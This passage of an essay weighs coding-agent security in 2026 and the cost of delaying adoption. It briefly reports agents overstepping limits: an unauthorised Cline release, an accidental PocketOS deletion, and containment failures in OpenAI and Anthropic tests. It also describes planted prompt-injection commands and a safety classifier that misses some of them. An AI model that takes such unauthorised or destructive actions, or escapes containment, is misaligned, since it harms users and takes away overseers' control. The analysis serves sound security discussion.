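Willison predicted that 2026 would bring "a challenger disaster for coding agents security". The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had known about damage to the seals in its booster rockets, but 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. Developers who run agents in bypass mode are in a similar position, since each session that ends without trouble makes the next seem safer.

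As of early December 2026, no public event clearly matches the prediction. The most serious candidates each fall short in some way:

- Cline's unauthorised release only installed a legitimate program.
- The PocketOS deletion was an accident with no attacker.
- The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace reached at most 5,000 users.
- Moody's documented containment failures during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but these happened in the developers' own evaluations, not in customers' use of coding agents.

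The November outages don't count either, because nobody has linked them to an attack on coding agents. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that an unclassified CIA system suffered a cyberattack that month, but it isn't publicly known who was responsible, and no published evidence connects the attack with a coding agent.

Willison didn't define what would count as a disaster, so some people might accept a smaller event. One year without a disaster is also weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because even if the chance were 50% a year, half of all years would pass without one. Willison's critics have stronger evidence in newer models, which resist far more planted instructions than those of 2025 did. But in the Cline and Cursor cases, the attackers' own choices and mistakes seem to have limited the harm more than any defence did.

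### Who expects the gap to widen

Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, argues in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap* (2026) that AI coding is making the problem worse. Veracode sells tools meant to close that gap, but the model independently supports his argument, because in it more code means more flaws unless something else improves at the same rate. The Linux Foundation and ProjectDiscovery surveys are also consistent with his position, as are the longer repair times Verizon reports.

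Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance is more hopeful. He told Forlini that discovery and patching are following a "bell curve", which should peak and then decline as organisations fix the underlying problems. He compared this work to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

This is plausible for old code, which contains a finite number of flaws. PHP may have thousands, but each one needs fixing only once. Agents, however, keep adding flaws as they write new code, so the curve will come down only if checks on that code improve enough or agents write cleaner code. Steinhauer and Wysopal could therefore both be right for a while, because the backlog of old flaws could shrink while the backlog in new software grows.

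Anthropic's case rests on the quality of checks. Cat Wu told Willison that for risks such as prompt injection and data theft, auto mode is far safer than "the average human reviewer". In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed 86.4% of planted commands and the classifier missed 11%. But if people who switched to auto mode let their agents propose about eight times as many dangerous actions, just as many would get through as before. The classifier also doesn't check whether code is secure, so the argument applies to code only if automated reviewers are similarly better than people at checking that, and there is less evidence on this.

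In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They were writing about AI in general, but their view fits repair work well. OpenAI's agents, for example, can draft patches faster than maintainers can review them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. An agent can check whether an attack works, but the shop has to decide who should see an invoice.

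The best objection is that the pace of defence depends on organisations much more than the pace of adoption does. A developer can install an agent, save an allow-rule for Python and triple the number of changes within a week, without waiting for anyone. A company needs months to review those changes, test patches and hire people to install them. If so, slow institutions don't limit the risks the way they limit the benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues' view would support Wysopal's conclusion. Their call for institutional reform is consistent with that reading.

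### What delay would cost

Security concerns are already holding some organisations back from adopting AI. The Linux Foundation (2026) found that the share of respondents who named security and privacy concerns as a barrier to adoption rose from 17% in 2024 to 48% in 2026, though the question covered all kinds of AI, not just coding agents.

Respondents to Black Duck's survey said that AI coding assistants save developers an average of eight hours a week, which gives a rough idea of how much time developers lose when adoption is delayed. The figure is self-reported and may be too high, since 74% of top executives reported a major improvement in productivity but only 38% of the people doing the technical work did.

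Suppose the invented team has 100 developers who work 40 hours a week. If agents save each of them eight hours a week and they spend that time writing more code, the team makes about 25% more changes, and its backlog grows by 2.5 flaws a week. Delaying adoption by 13 weeks would avoid about 33 extra flaws but lose the 10,400 hours agents would have saved, or about 320 hours per flaw avoided. The delay could be worthwhile for software that controls medical devices, where one flaw might be catastrophic, but it would not be for most internal tools.

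The team could also adopt agents at once and spend a tenth of the saved time, or 80 hours a week, on security. It would have five more flaws to correct each week, counting those caught before release, so it could spend 16 hours on each. On these assumptions, the team could keep up if somebody set the time aside. Keeping up would be much harder if agents tripled the amount of code, or if each repair needed long testing on live systems.

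Delaying the use of coding agents also gives a company only limited protection. The DevOps survey found that open-source software makes up an average of 59% of the code that organisations run in production. A bank that banned coding agents would still have to patch PHP and Java, and attackers would still use AI to search for machines it hadn't patched. If the bank also banned AI tools that find flaws, it would lose some of the help it needs with patching.

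A company can instead delay particular uses. It could let agents write internal tools now, but not customer-facing pages until someone has written down who may see which data. It could also cap the number of agent-written changes a team merges each week at what its reviewers can handle, and raise the cap as the checks improve.
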